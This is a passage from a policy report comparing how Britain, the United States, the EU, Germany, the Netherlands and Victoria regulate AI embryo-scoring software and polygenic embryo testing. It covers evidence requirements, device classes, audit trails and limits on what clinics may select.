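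The HFEA says it does not matter where the analysis is done. A clinic may select an embryo only on information from a test with a permitted purpose, so Thompson says a British clinician who acts on a preference based on polygenic results breaks the law and would face regulatory action. He relies on a licence condition that bars the transfer of an embryo if the embryo, or material taken from it, has undergone an unauthorised genetic test.

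That condition is hard to apply here. The American company analyses a data file and never handles the embryo or its cells, so a court would have to decide whether the analysis counts as a test of the embryo. If it does, the condition read literally would bar every embryo in the file, including the one the clinic would have chosen anyway. Thompson doesn't claim this, and his broader argument about permitted purposes does not depend on the condition.

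Enforcement is also difficult. Suppose a clinic prefers embryo 3 and the couple asks for embryo 1, which is of similar quality. If they say that an American report gave embryo 1 a higher predicted IQ, the clinic must refuse to act on it. If they give no reason, the clinic may never find out about the report. BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* quotes Hickman, who alerted the HFEA to the problem, as doubting that a judge would make a patient accept embryo 3. Nobody appears to have tested her prediction in court. A clinic could avoid most of these disputes by always following its own ranking, but patients would then lose a say in choices that have nothing to do with genetics.

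The HFEA has therefore also tried to limit access to the data. It maintains that an embryo's data are not the patient's personal data if nobody can lawfully use them for treatment decisions in Britain, so patients have no automatic right to the full sequence. The reply in BioNews counters that genetic data linked to an identifiable patient are normally personal data, and that neither the courts nor the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, has settled the question.

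The HFEA's position is open to challenge because an embryo's genome reveals a good deal about both genetic parents, whether or not a clinic can use it to choose an embryo. Even if the HFEA is right, the lack of a right to the file does not stop a laboratory from handing it over voluntarily. HFEA staff have said they will consider dealing with this in the contracts between clinics and testing companies. In May 2026 the HFEA's board agreed to publish a clear statement on polygenic testing and access to embryo data.

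### Findings that the clinic did not ask for

Sequencing for one disease can reveal many others. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 25 September 2025* (2025) record that testing companies often report more than clinics request and could filter the results for British clinics but choose not to. A clear majority of the board agreed that a clinic may use additional genetic information if the original test was done for a permitted purpose and the additional information also serves one.

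The board distinguishes additional findings, which someone deliberately looks for, from incidental findings, which turn up unavoidably. Suppose a laboratory tests a couple's embryos for Huntington's disease. If it also searches for an inherited cancer variant, the result is an additional finding. If it cannot read the Huntington's gene without noticing a harmful deletion nearby, the deletion is an incidental finding.

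The draft minutes of the May 2026 meeting, published by HFEA, record these decisions:

- Clinics must record why they are testing when they use the live-birth purpose or need to establish whose eggs and sperm produced an embryo. Staff had proposed exempting tests for whole-chromosome abnormalities from the first requirement. Clinics will keep the records for inspection and need not send them to the HFEA.
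- When testing for a serious disease, clinics may in principle also look for some other approved conditions. They must record the reason for each addition.
- Clinics may report an unavoidable incidental finding if it meets a permitted purpose. If the condition seems serious but is not on the approved list, the clinic must apply for approval.
- The HFEA will withdraw a blanket approval for "chromosomal rearrangements (various)", which staff feared was allowing tests for small deletions with minimal or unknown effects.

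The difficulty is deciding which additional tests to allow. Board members thought a complete ban on additional testing would be too restrictive, but they wanted to see the detailed guidance before clinics received it. Staff had suggested limiting tests either to conditions that the patient had discussed with a counsellor and individually accepted, or to conditions related to the original one. One member thought clinics should not look for a condition unless the parents had a known predisposition to it.

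A limit based on family risk would prevent more unnecessary exclusions than one based on consent. In the earlier example of 1,000 embryos screened without a known family disease, 91% of those flagged were unaffected, and obtaining consent would not have changed that. A family-risk limit would also reduce an unfairness that the board discussed, in which a couple who already qualify for one disease test could screen for unrelated conditions while a couple having only PGT-A could not.

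None of these decisions settles how a laboratory should use AlphaMissense or a similar model. The HFEA approves conditions, but the laboratory decides whether a variant is likely to cause one. A variant of uncertain significance does not count as a significant risk just because the disease it might cause is on the approved list. The forthcoming guidance could make this explicit. In July 2026, staff aimed to report back to the board in September.

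### What clinics must show before using AI

A clinic that uses an AI tool has to satisfy the HFEA's ordinary rules, though nobody wrote them with AI in mind. In a November 2025 paper, HFEA staff listed the evidence that inspectors expect:

- validation of the tool
- risk assessments
- staff competence and human oversight
- data assurance, which presumably covers the quality and security of the data
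- compliance with other regulators' standards, including registration with the MHRA where the tool is a medical device

A clinic using an image score might show that it has tested the model on videos from its own incubators, has a plan for software failure, and has trained embryologists to override the score. If the clinic used an unregistered device, the HFEA could find it in breach of its licence conditions.

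According to the paper, the HFEA has no in-house expertise to assess an algorithm or its technical design, and it does not state whether an AI tool is safe or effective. Its inspectors rely on standards that other regulators set, and they must be able to recognise unsafe use. A clinic could therefore pass an inspection with a well-documented model that has never been shown to raise the birth rate.

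Other bodies cover parts of the problem. The Information Commissioner's Office regulates the use of patient data. The General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI, and the Health and Care Professions Council regulates embryologists. A panel representing licensed clinics told the HFEA that AI-specific guidance could help keep standards consistent between clinics and clarify how inspectors will assess the tools. The HFEA responded with a web page that sets out its position and links to other regulators' guidance.

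The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 19 November 2025* (2025) show that the board made no formal decision to introduce new AI rules. The chair concluded that the HFEA needed to consider regulation now, decide which uses mattered most and draw up a plan for the next few years. Patient information and changes to inspections were only possibilities. Members also suggested writing to a new national commission on AI in healthcare about devices used in fertility treatment.

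According to the same minutes, the HFEA committee that approves diseases for testing considered using AI to help review the list, but the AI made mistakes about recessive inheritance or the relevant medical specialism for a third of the conditions. This probably prompted the staff warning about chatbots mentioned earlier. If the same error rate applied to all of the roughly 2,000 conditions, about 670 entries would contain a mistake. The minutes do not name the model, and newer models may do better.

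### What the scientific committee said in 2026

The HFEA's scientific committee advises the board and keeps the list of authorised laboratory processes. At its February 2026 meeting, members discussed the weak validation of most AI tools and the lack of randomised trials in diverse populations. According to the HFEA, they also worried that chatbots that look up documents before answering could mislead patients yet fall outside the existing device rules.

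The committee emphasised that consultants, embryologists and other qualified professionals should remain responsible for clinical decisions. This principle is sound but insufficient as a safeguard, because embryologists who make the final decision may still follow a wrong score. Inspectors' new questions cover validation, staff training and patient information, and the answers should at least show whether a clinic has thought about the problem.

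In June, one member said that the evidence for AI embryo assessment came largely from retrospective and cohort studies and lacked randomised trials. That is fair for most products, although iDAScore and Embryo Predict have each been tested in a trial. Members were also concerned about the marketing of AI for choosing sperm. One noted that egg scoring may be more useful in countries that limit how many eggs a clinic can fertilise, which Britain does not do.

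### What a black rating means

The HFEA rates optional treatment add-ons to help patients judge whether they are worth paying for. *HFEA Chair Julia Chain on what genomics mean for fertility treatment* describes five ratings, which reflect the evidence from high-quality studies. Time-lapse imaging is rated black, which means it has no effect on treatment outcomes. A red rating is more serious than a black one, because it can mean that an add-on raises safety concerns or makes treatment less effective.

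The rating covers time-lapse incubators and the algorithms used with them, and it reflects the disappointing trials described earlier. It is not a separate rating of each model, and it doesn't prevent a clinic from offering the technology. The HFEA cannot control prices either, but it supports a professional statement that discourages charging for experimental treatments. In June 2026 the scientific committee recommended reminding clinics about that statement.

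In 2024 the committee decided that a technology should count as an add-on only if patients can choose it and pay for it directly. An optional AI tool that costs £995 a cycle would fit this definition, but the same tool would not if the clinic used it for everyone and included the cost in the basic price. Those patients would still pay for the tool but would have no rating to help them judge it. In November 2025 one board member argued against classing AI as an add-on at all, because it could become a routine part of treatment. If that happens, patients will need another source of independent information about it.

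### Device classes and reform

British device law sorts products into classes by their intended purpose and risk. The class determines how much evidence a manufacturer needs and who checks it. Software that assesses eggs, sperm or embryos is in Class I, the lowest class, according to the HFEA's November 2025 paper. If a Class I product is neither sterile nor used for measuring, the manufacturer certifies that it meets the rules. In the higher classes, an independent approved body must take part in the assessment.

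A manufacturer that self-certifies its software must still register it with the MHRA before selling it in Great Britain, monitor it afterwards and report adverse incidents. But a safety mark on a Class I embryo score means only that the company has declared that its product complies, not that an outside body has checked the evidence.

Monitoring after sale is also harder for an embryo score than for most devices. A nurse may see a broken infusion pump injure a patient. But if a fault ranks the second-best embryo first, the patient either becomes pregnant or has a failed transfer, both ordinary results of IVF. Nobody will report an incident unless someone compares the scores with those from a corrected version, as in the earlier example of uneven lighting.

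The MHRA is reforming the rules through its Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme. The plans include device classes that better match the risk to patients, guidance on making AI models understandable, and clearer requirements for clinical evidence. The MHRA also intends to simplify how manufacturers report and manage changes to a model, which matters for embryo scores because retraining a model can change how it ranks embryos. It is also reviewing its guidance on devices that healthcare providers make for themselves, which could affect clinics that build their own embryo models.

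HFEA staff expect the MHRA to revise the classification rules and say fertility tools may move to a higher class with stricter requirements. An approved body would then have to examine embryo-scoring software before it went on sale. This would be an improvement, but the body would not necessarily require a trial showing that the software leads to more births. If a company claims only that its software ranks embryos consistently and saves time, an assessor might reasonably ask for evidence of just those two things.

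The Department of Health and Social Care set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to recommend a future framework. In November the reforms were still in progress, and embryo software remained in Class I. HFEA's chair and chief executive wrote in their July 2026 report that they met the "National AI Chairs commission", probably the same body, on 24 June. The report does not describe the discussion.

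### Unintended selection falls between the rules

None of these rules clearly requires anyone to check whether an AI's ranking of embryos changes which traits children are born with. Embryo-testing law covers deliberate tests, and the ban on sex selection covers practices designed to produce one sex. Device law requires a product to be safe and to perform as its maker intends, but a model that favours male embryos may still predict pregnancy as intended. The HFEA's November 2025 paper lists seven risks of AI, including biased data and excessive reliance on the software, but unintended selection is not among them.

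The HFEA could probably close part of this gap without a new Act. It already uses licence conditions to control non-invasive tests of viability, and in May 2026 it agreed to make clinics record their reasons for certain genetic tests. It could use the same powers to make clinics keep the provenance records described earlier. Inspectors could check that those records exist without understanding the algorithm.

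## What the United States, the European Union and other jurisdictions require

In the United States, software that scores embryo images is a medical device, and its maker normally needs FDA clearance before selling it. Polygenic scores, which are calculated from an embryo's DNA, usually come from tests that a company runs in its own laboratory, and the FDA has had little power over such tests since a court ruling in March 2025. Tests sold for choosing traits therefore face looser rules than tools that may shift traits by accident.

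### Embryo-image software as a medical device

FDA's *Classification of the Assisted Reproduction Embryo Image Assessment System* (2015) created a separate category for these products and put them in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, with requirements called special controls. Under the current text in eCFR's *Assisted Reproduction Devices*, the maker must show in clinical testing that the device predicts embryo development. The maker must also report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values for both embryos and patients, validate the software and analyse its hazards.

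The special controls suit a camera in an incubator better than an algorithm. They list nine non-clinical tests, including light exposure, cleaning, packaging and electrical safety. Only the ninth deals specifically with the prediction algorithm, which must give reproducible results. A finished model should pass this test easily, but the wording does not clearly require a developer to show that a retrained version would rank the same embryo first.

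Most new products in the category reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA has cleared two AI products this way since August 2025.

| | CHLOE BLAST | Embryo Predict |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 15 August 2025 | 15 May 2026 |
| Input | Time-lapse video up to day 3 | Still image from day 5, 6 or 7, with patient data |
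| Output | Likelihood of becoming a blastocyst | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Main clinical study | 703 embryos from 59 patients, observational | The LOTUS randomised trial |
| Embryologist's part | Assesses the embryos before seeing the score | Decides which embryos are suitable, then may overrule the score |

Both companies compared their product with Eeva, an older system that tracked early cell divisions and rated an embryo's chance of becoming a blastocyst. Embryo Predict scores embryos that are already blastocysts and uses a different kind of algorithm. The FDA still accepted the comparison because Embryo Predict and Eeva both help an embryologist choose an embryo, and the agency saw no new kind of safety question. Equivalence to Eeva is weak evidence that the software will help a patient have a baby.

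The CHLOE BLAST study shows why the purpose of a score matters. Innolitics' *CHLOE BLAST*, which reproduces the FDA's records, reports that embryologists using the score recognised 44% of the embryos that would fail to become blastocysts, up from 25% without it. But they recognised 85% of those that would succeed, down from 89%. That may be a good trade-off for choosing which embryo to transfer first. If a clinic used the same judgements to discard embryos, it would lose about five more of every hundred that could have become blastocysts than it would without the score.

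According to the public summary for Embryo Predict, about 76% of the 25 patients whose embryologist overruled the score became pregnant, compared with 72% of those whose embryologist followed it. Alife Health reasonably concludes that overruling did no apparent harm, but with only 25 patients, the true pregnancy rate when the score is overruled could be anywhere from about 57% to 89%.

The summary gives less information about safety. The LOTUS investigators recorded no device-related adverse events, but a wrong embryo ranking would not look like an adverse event. The summary has no results on the babies' sex or health. Only 16 of the 283 patients in the main analysis were Black, too few to show whether the model works as well for Black patients as for others. The special controls do not require results by ancestry.

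The FDA cleared Embryo Predict only for embryos that an embryologist has already judged suitable. Discarding an embryo because of a low score would fall outside that use, but the agency regulates the product and generally leaves medical practice to doctors and the states. It also requires makers to report adverse events, label each device with an identifier and document design changes. These requirements help trace a version of the device to the clinic, but they do not require the clinic to keep the scores of sibling embryos it did not select.

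### Genetic tests from a single laboratory

A laboratory-developed test is one that a laboratory designs and runs itself, on samples customers send in, instead of selling a test kit. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA long maintained that it could regulate these tests as medical devices but generally chose not to. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased in device requirements for most of them over four years.

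On 31 March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)*, the court held that laboratory-developed tests are not devices, and the ruling in practice removes most if not all of them from the FDA's control. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the earlier wording of its regulations.

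Some lawyers read the ruling more narrowly, including one quoted in Titus (2025) who thinks people have misunderstood how far it goes. In *FDA Has Future Avenues to LDT Oversight* (Wallask 2025), experts suggest that the agency may still regulate some laboratory tests through its authority over diagnostic software. This could matter for polygenic scores, which depend heavily on software. If a laboratory bought its scoring program from another company, the program might be a device, while a program written by the laboratory's own staff to do the same calculation might count as part of its test.

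The laboratories must still comply with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), federal standards that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services enforce. CLIA covers staff, quality control and the accuracy of a laboratory's measurements, but it does not require proof that the result predicts what the customer cares about. A company could comply with CLIA and read every variant in an embryo correctly while greatly overstating what those variants reveal about the child's future IQ.

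Even these standards do not cover embryo grading, because CLIA treats embryology as work on cells rather than as testing (Curchoe 2023, *Unlock the algorithms*). The regulatory status of a model that a clinic builds for its own use is therefore unclear. The clinic does not sell the model, so the FDA may never review it, and CLIA inspectors have no embryology standard to apply. Curchoe asks whether predictive algorithms in reproduction should count as devices or as laboratory-developed tests. Since the Texas ruling, classifying them as laboratory-developed tests would mean almost no federal review.

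States can fill part of the gap. New York has long required laboratories that test samples from its residents to hold a state permit, and its health department reviews many laboratory-developed tests before laboratories may offer them there. These rules give New York patients a protection that federal law does not, but a company can still sell a test elsewhere without meeting them.

The Enhancing CLIA Act, which Representative Neal Dunn introduced on 19 May 2026, would strengthen CLIA. Covington (2026) describes it as the first proposal in Congress on diagnostic tests since the ruling. The bill would leave these tests with the CLIA regulator, whereas the earlier VALID Act would have given the FDA authority over them. According to ADLM's *Lab Advocate*, it would also create new mechanisms related to validation. In *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026),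 Arnold & Porter advises companies to prepare for a more formal system of this kind. The bill would help patients who are choosing embryos only if laboratories had to validate the prediction as well as the DNA reading.

### Advertising and lawsuits

Neither the FDA nor the Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, appears to have acted publicly against a polygenic embryo test by early December 2026. The September ruling against Nucleus, which The Biotech Times reported, came from the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. Companies follow its recommendations voluntarily, but if a company refuses, the body can refer the case to the government. In December CBS News reported that Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence.

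Patients can sue, but they may struggle to prove that a test harmed them. Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims* describes a proposed class action accusing a clinic chain of marketing embryo genetic tests deceptively. A federal judge in Colorado dismissed it because none of the patients claimed that her own test was inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy. If a clinic discards an embryo after a wrong result, the patient will rarely be able to make that claim, because she can't retest the embryo. Stored DNA data and a record of the decision would give her evidence to examine.

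### One product under three European laws

Embryo Predict also gained certification under the EU's Medical Device Regulation in October 2025 (Gullapalli, 2025, *Alife Health's AI embryo selection tool gains CE mark*), seven months before its American clearance. CHLOE EQ gained the same certification in July 2022, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, which adds that clinicians can see the measurements behind its rankings and that a person always makes the final decision.

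The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products that support conception. Software that informs treatment decisions normally falls into Class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must examine the maker's evidence. In Britain, makers of embryo software can certify it themselves.

Two laws from 2024 add to this. The AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body. The Regulation on Substances of Human Origin covers how clinics handle eggs, sperm and embryos. For a product like Embryo Predict, the main duties would be:

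| | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act | Substances of human origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Clinical evidence for the intended use | Relevant, sufficiently representative training and test data, with checks for harmful bias | Evidence on the clinic's process |
| Logging | Device identifier and technical file | Automatic logs, which maker and clinic keep for at least six months | Traceability of cells for decades |
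| Human oversight | Instructions and any training needed for safe use | Trained staff who can override the system and know the risk of automation bias | Qualified staff at the clinic |
| Outcome monitoring | Follow-up after sale and reports of serious incidents | A plan for monitoring performance throughout use | Reports of serious adverse reactions, including in children born |

As of December 2026, only the rules in the first column apply in full. Most of the substances regulation applies from 7 August 2027, and until then an older directive on tissues and cells requires traceability. As adopted, the AI Act would apply its high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in December 2025 it proposed regulating AI devices mainly through device law. Both dates are still in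 the future, but a company should check the current consolidated Act before relying on either.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems may never apply to the present version of Embryo Predict. The Act exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, 2 August 2026 in the original text, unless their design later changes significantly. If Alife Health was already selling the software in Europe before then, it could avoid the new duties as long as it did not significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to keep an old model in use when a better one is available.

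The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for IVF. Six months after a successful transfer, the patient is still pregnant, and the embryo's frozen siblings may stay in storage for years. The Act does require a period that suits the system's purpose, so a regulator could insist on longer. The cell-traceability rules require records to be kept long enough, but those records track where an embryo went, and a clinic could comply without recording the model's score.

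The rule on bias could in principle cover a skew towards boys. Makers must look for biases that may harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. An embryo that a clinic never transfers is probably not a person with those rights, and the child who is born has not suffered discrimination by being born. A regulator would therefore need to base its case on the effect on society. Explicit guidance that makers must test embryo scores on sibling embryos of known sex would be much easier to enforce.

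The substances regulation addresses the health of future children more directly, but software that only changes the order in which embryos are transferred may not count as a change to the clinic's process under that regulation. If a national authority decided that it did, the authority could ask the clinic for follow-up data. Otherwise, monitoring would depend on the manufacturer, which does not normally see birth records.

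European law also covers tests and tools that an institution makes for itself. A hospital can use its own device or genetic test without a CE mark only if it meets certain conditions, such as documenting how the product works and justifying why a commercial one would not be suitable. These conditions are less demanding than a notified body's review, but they give a regulator more to inspect than American law does for a clinic's own embryo-selection model.

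### What countries allow clinics to select

EU device law governs whether a test works as its maker intends, but each member state decides what clinics may use it for. Ishii compares the rules on embryo testing in ten countries and finds that polygenic selection is clearly allowed only in the United States and explicitly unlawful only in Britain. He infers that seven others, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, probably do not permit it, because they limit testing to purposes such as avoiding serious hereditary disease. Russia's broader wording might allow it for some diseases.

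Of the roughly 2.5 million IVF cycles that Ishii reports for these countries in 2019, 86% took place in the eight that prohibit or probably prohibit polygenic selection and 7% in the United States. A test that American parents can buy freely is therefore off limits, at least on paper, to most IVF patients in the countries he covers. His reading depends on general wording in the rules, though. China's rules date from 2001 and 2003, long before anyone sold a polygenic embryo test.

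Germany's Embryo Protection Act bans genetic testing of embryos except to avoid a serious genetic illness or an abnormality that would lead to stillbirth or miscarriage, and an ethics commission has to approve the test. A couple who wanted to choose the embryo with the lowest diabetes risk would probably not meet these criteria, however accurate the risk score. Ishii points out that Germany and Italy once banned embryo testing altogether and relaxed their laws after public debate or court rulings, so the present limits may not be permanent.

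These bans place few limits on image scores. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which binds France, Spain and other countries, prohibits using fertility treatment to choose a child's sex except to avoid a serious sex-linked disease. Like British law, it concerns deliberate choice and probably does not cover an unintended skew toward one sex.

### Licensing in Victoria and payment in the Netherlands

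Clinics in the Australian state of Victoria must register with the state and hold national accreditation. State law bans choosing an embryo's sex for social reasons, and the health department can attach conditions to a clinic's registration. The department could use this power to require clinics to keep a provenance record or check a new model on their own patients, without a new law on AI.

The people who check the model have less formal oversight. Pillay (2025) notes in *ART In Focus* that embryologists in Australia, unlike those in Britain and New Zealand, are not regulated health professionals and have no formal duty to keep up their training. Requiring a human to make the final choice is a weaker safeguard if nobody has to ensure that the human can still grade embryos.

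Registration and accreditation also failed to prevent a mistake at Monash IVF, an Australian chain. It sold a test that checked an embryo's chromosomes using cell-free DNA instead of a biopsy. More than 700 patients joined a class action, claiming that the company had not told them about the higher risk of wrong results. Monash IVF settled in August 2024 for A$56 million without admitting liability. Pillay reports that, according to a revised fact sheet, the test matched the standard one only 75% to 85% of the time. If the match rate was 80% and errors were independent, a patient with five embryos had only about a one-in-three chance that all five results matched.

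The Netherlands caps prices nationally and bans charging for unproven extras. King's Global Affairs traces the ban to a rule that insured care must be of proven effectiveness. Under the ban, a company that wants Dutch patients to pay for its embryo score needs evidence that the score helps them. This is a stronger incentive to run a good trial than a British black rating, which a clinic can ignore.

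The rule only stops clinics from charging for an unproven model. A clinic may still use one at its own expense, and might want to if the software saves enough of its embryologists' time. One Dutch university centre already funds its own research on time-lapse imaging and AI. A model can favour male embryos or discard good ones whether or not the clinic charges for it, so the Netherlands would still need records and audits to detect these problems.

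### Prohibition or cautious use

Ishii wants professional societies and governments to warn the public about polygenic selection now, then write explicit rules. He thinks they should consider banning it while its reliability remains uncertain. Hokkaido University notes that many countries have no clear regulations on it. Ishii suggests that some countries might eventually permit it for serious diseases that begin late in life and have no good treatment.

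Ishii's main argument is that the benefits of selection depend on how the child is raised. A low score for diabetes helps only if the child also eats well and exercises, and a high score for intelligence helps only if someone teaches and encourages the child. Ishii fears that parents who put great faith in genes will neglect this care. They may also impose a strict upbringing to protect their investment, which the child may come to resent. He cites a survey in which Americans' most frequent concern about the technology was false expectations.

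That survey measured people's fears rather than parents' behaviour. Parents who spend thousands of dollars on a child's prospects before birth might well spend more on education and healthcare afterwards. The argument supports counselling and follow-up studies better than it supports a ban. The lack of evidence on how selection affects pregnancies and children is a stronger reason for a temporary ban.

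If a country does permit cautious use, Ishii argues that parents should tell their children that they were selected this way. Children who agree should also learn their own scores, with genetic counselling to explain them. Someone would have to keep the report and the version of the score for decades, which few test companies can promise to do. A national register would be a safer place for these records.

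Deciding which diseases qualify would be difficult. Limiting selection to untreatable diseases would probably exclude type 2 diabetes, one of the conditions that polygenic scores predict best. A disease with no treatment in 2026 may also have a good one by the time a child born that year is 60. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* points out that a score cannot show how severe a condition would be. A regulator could therefore approve selection against a disease because it is serious, without knowing whether selection prevents severe cases or mainly mild ones.

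### Algorithms that change after approval

Most device rules are designed for products that stay the same after review. A developer of embryo scores may want to retrain its model every year with data on new births, or let it learn continuously. Patients may wait a long time for improvements if every update needs a full review, but if no update does, the model in use may soon differ greatly from the one the regulator examined.

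The FDA's compromise is a *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress authorised in 2022. The maker specifies in advance what it may change, how it will test each change, and what results the new version must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release updates within the plan without applying again. According to *K243851 CHLOE BLAST*, the FDA did not authorise such a plan for that product, so a significant change to its algorithm could need a new clearance. Similarly, the EU's AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the maker planned and a notified body assessed at the start.

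If a plan for updating an embryo score allows any version whose AUC stays above 0.70, two versions could both pass and still rank different sibling embryos first for many patients. A better plan would also limit how many patients' top-ranked embryo may change without a clear gain in accuracy, and would repeat the test for sex bias with each update.

Continuous learning can reinforce a model's errors in a way that a single update does not. If a model wrongly gives small blastocysts low scores, clinics will seldom transfer them, so the new data will contain few successful ones and provide little basis for correcting the error. The AI Act requires makers of systems that keep learning to guard against such feedback loops. Choosing at random between embryos with similar scores would help by producing data that the model's ranking has not shaped. It would also weaken unintended selection.

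Curchoe lists diverse data, evidence from real-world use and surveillance after sale among the issues that regulators have to address. These are sensible starting points, but surveillance also has to record the total number of cases in which a product is used. A company that receives only complaints cannot calculate whether its latest version leads to fewer births than the last.

### Whether ranking a patient's own embryos is low-risk

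Curchoe also makes the best argument for light regulation. Software that sets a drug dose can injure a patient, but Curchoe sees little or no risk in embryo-selection software because it chooses among embryos the patient already has and does not change the treatment. The company she works for is part of AIVF, which develops embryo-scoring software, but her argument deserves an answer on its merits. It also has support from Dirican's point that the order of transfer does not change the total chance of a baby for a patient who eventually uses all her embryos.

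The argument is sound for the patient's immediate physical safety but weaker for everything else. A poor ranking can delay her by months, which matters more at 41 than at 31. It can also change which child she has, and a cut-off for discarding embryos can leave her without a baby.

An error can also affect many patients without any of them noticing. If a faulty update lowered the pregnancy rate after a first transfer from 46% to 44%, no patient could tell, but there would be 2,000 fewer pregnancies from first transfers among 100,000 patients. A small preference for one sex would be just as hard to notice in a single family. Such errors would not become apparent on their own, as drug-dosing errors tend to.

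This supports a middle course. A model that only ranks suitable embryos, and that an embryologist can overrule, does not need the same evidence before sale as a device that could kill someone, but it does need sibling tests for bias, a record of each decision and pooled monitoring of births. A model that leads a clinic to discard embryos should meet a higher standard.

### The rules compared

In the table, "binding" includes conditions that a regulator can enforce. "Not found" is a weaker claim than "none", because a rule may exist in state law, a licence condition or a contract.

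| Jurisdiction | Evidence before use | Provenance | Human review | Audit after use | Limits on selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, image software | **Binding:** clinical performance and software validation | **Binding** for device identifiers and design changes; **not found** for sibling scores | **Binding** on the maker's stated use; **not found** as a duty on clinics | **Binding:** adverse-event reports; **not found** for effects on traits | **Not found** in federal law |
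| United States, laboratory genetic tests | **Binding:** laboratory quality; **proposed:** new validation mechanisms | **Binding** for general test records; **not found** for model versions | **Not found** for embryo rankings | **Not found** for births | **Not found** in federal law |
| European Union | **Binding:** clinical evidence under device law | **Binding** for tracing cells; AI logs **binding** from a later date | **Binding** from a later date under the AI Act | **Binding:** monitoring by the maker | **Binding** national rules, which differ |
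| Germany | EU rules | EU rules | EU rules; **binding** ethics review of genetic testing | EU rules | **Binding:** serious genetic illness, stillbirth or miscarriage |
| Netherlands | EU rules; **binding** proof of effectiveness before charging | EU rules | EU rules | EU rules | **Binding:** no social sex selection |
| Victoria, Australia | **Binding** in general under national device law | **Not found** for scores | **Not found**; embryologists are not regulated professionals | **Not found** for models | **Binding:** no social sex selection; national guidelines restrict genetic testing |
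| Britain | **Binding:** self-certification by the maker and validation by the clinic | **Not found** for scores | **Binding** through general licence rules | **Binding:** incident reports by the maker; **not found** for effects on traits | **Binding:** five permitted purposes; polygenic selection unlawful in the regulator's view |
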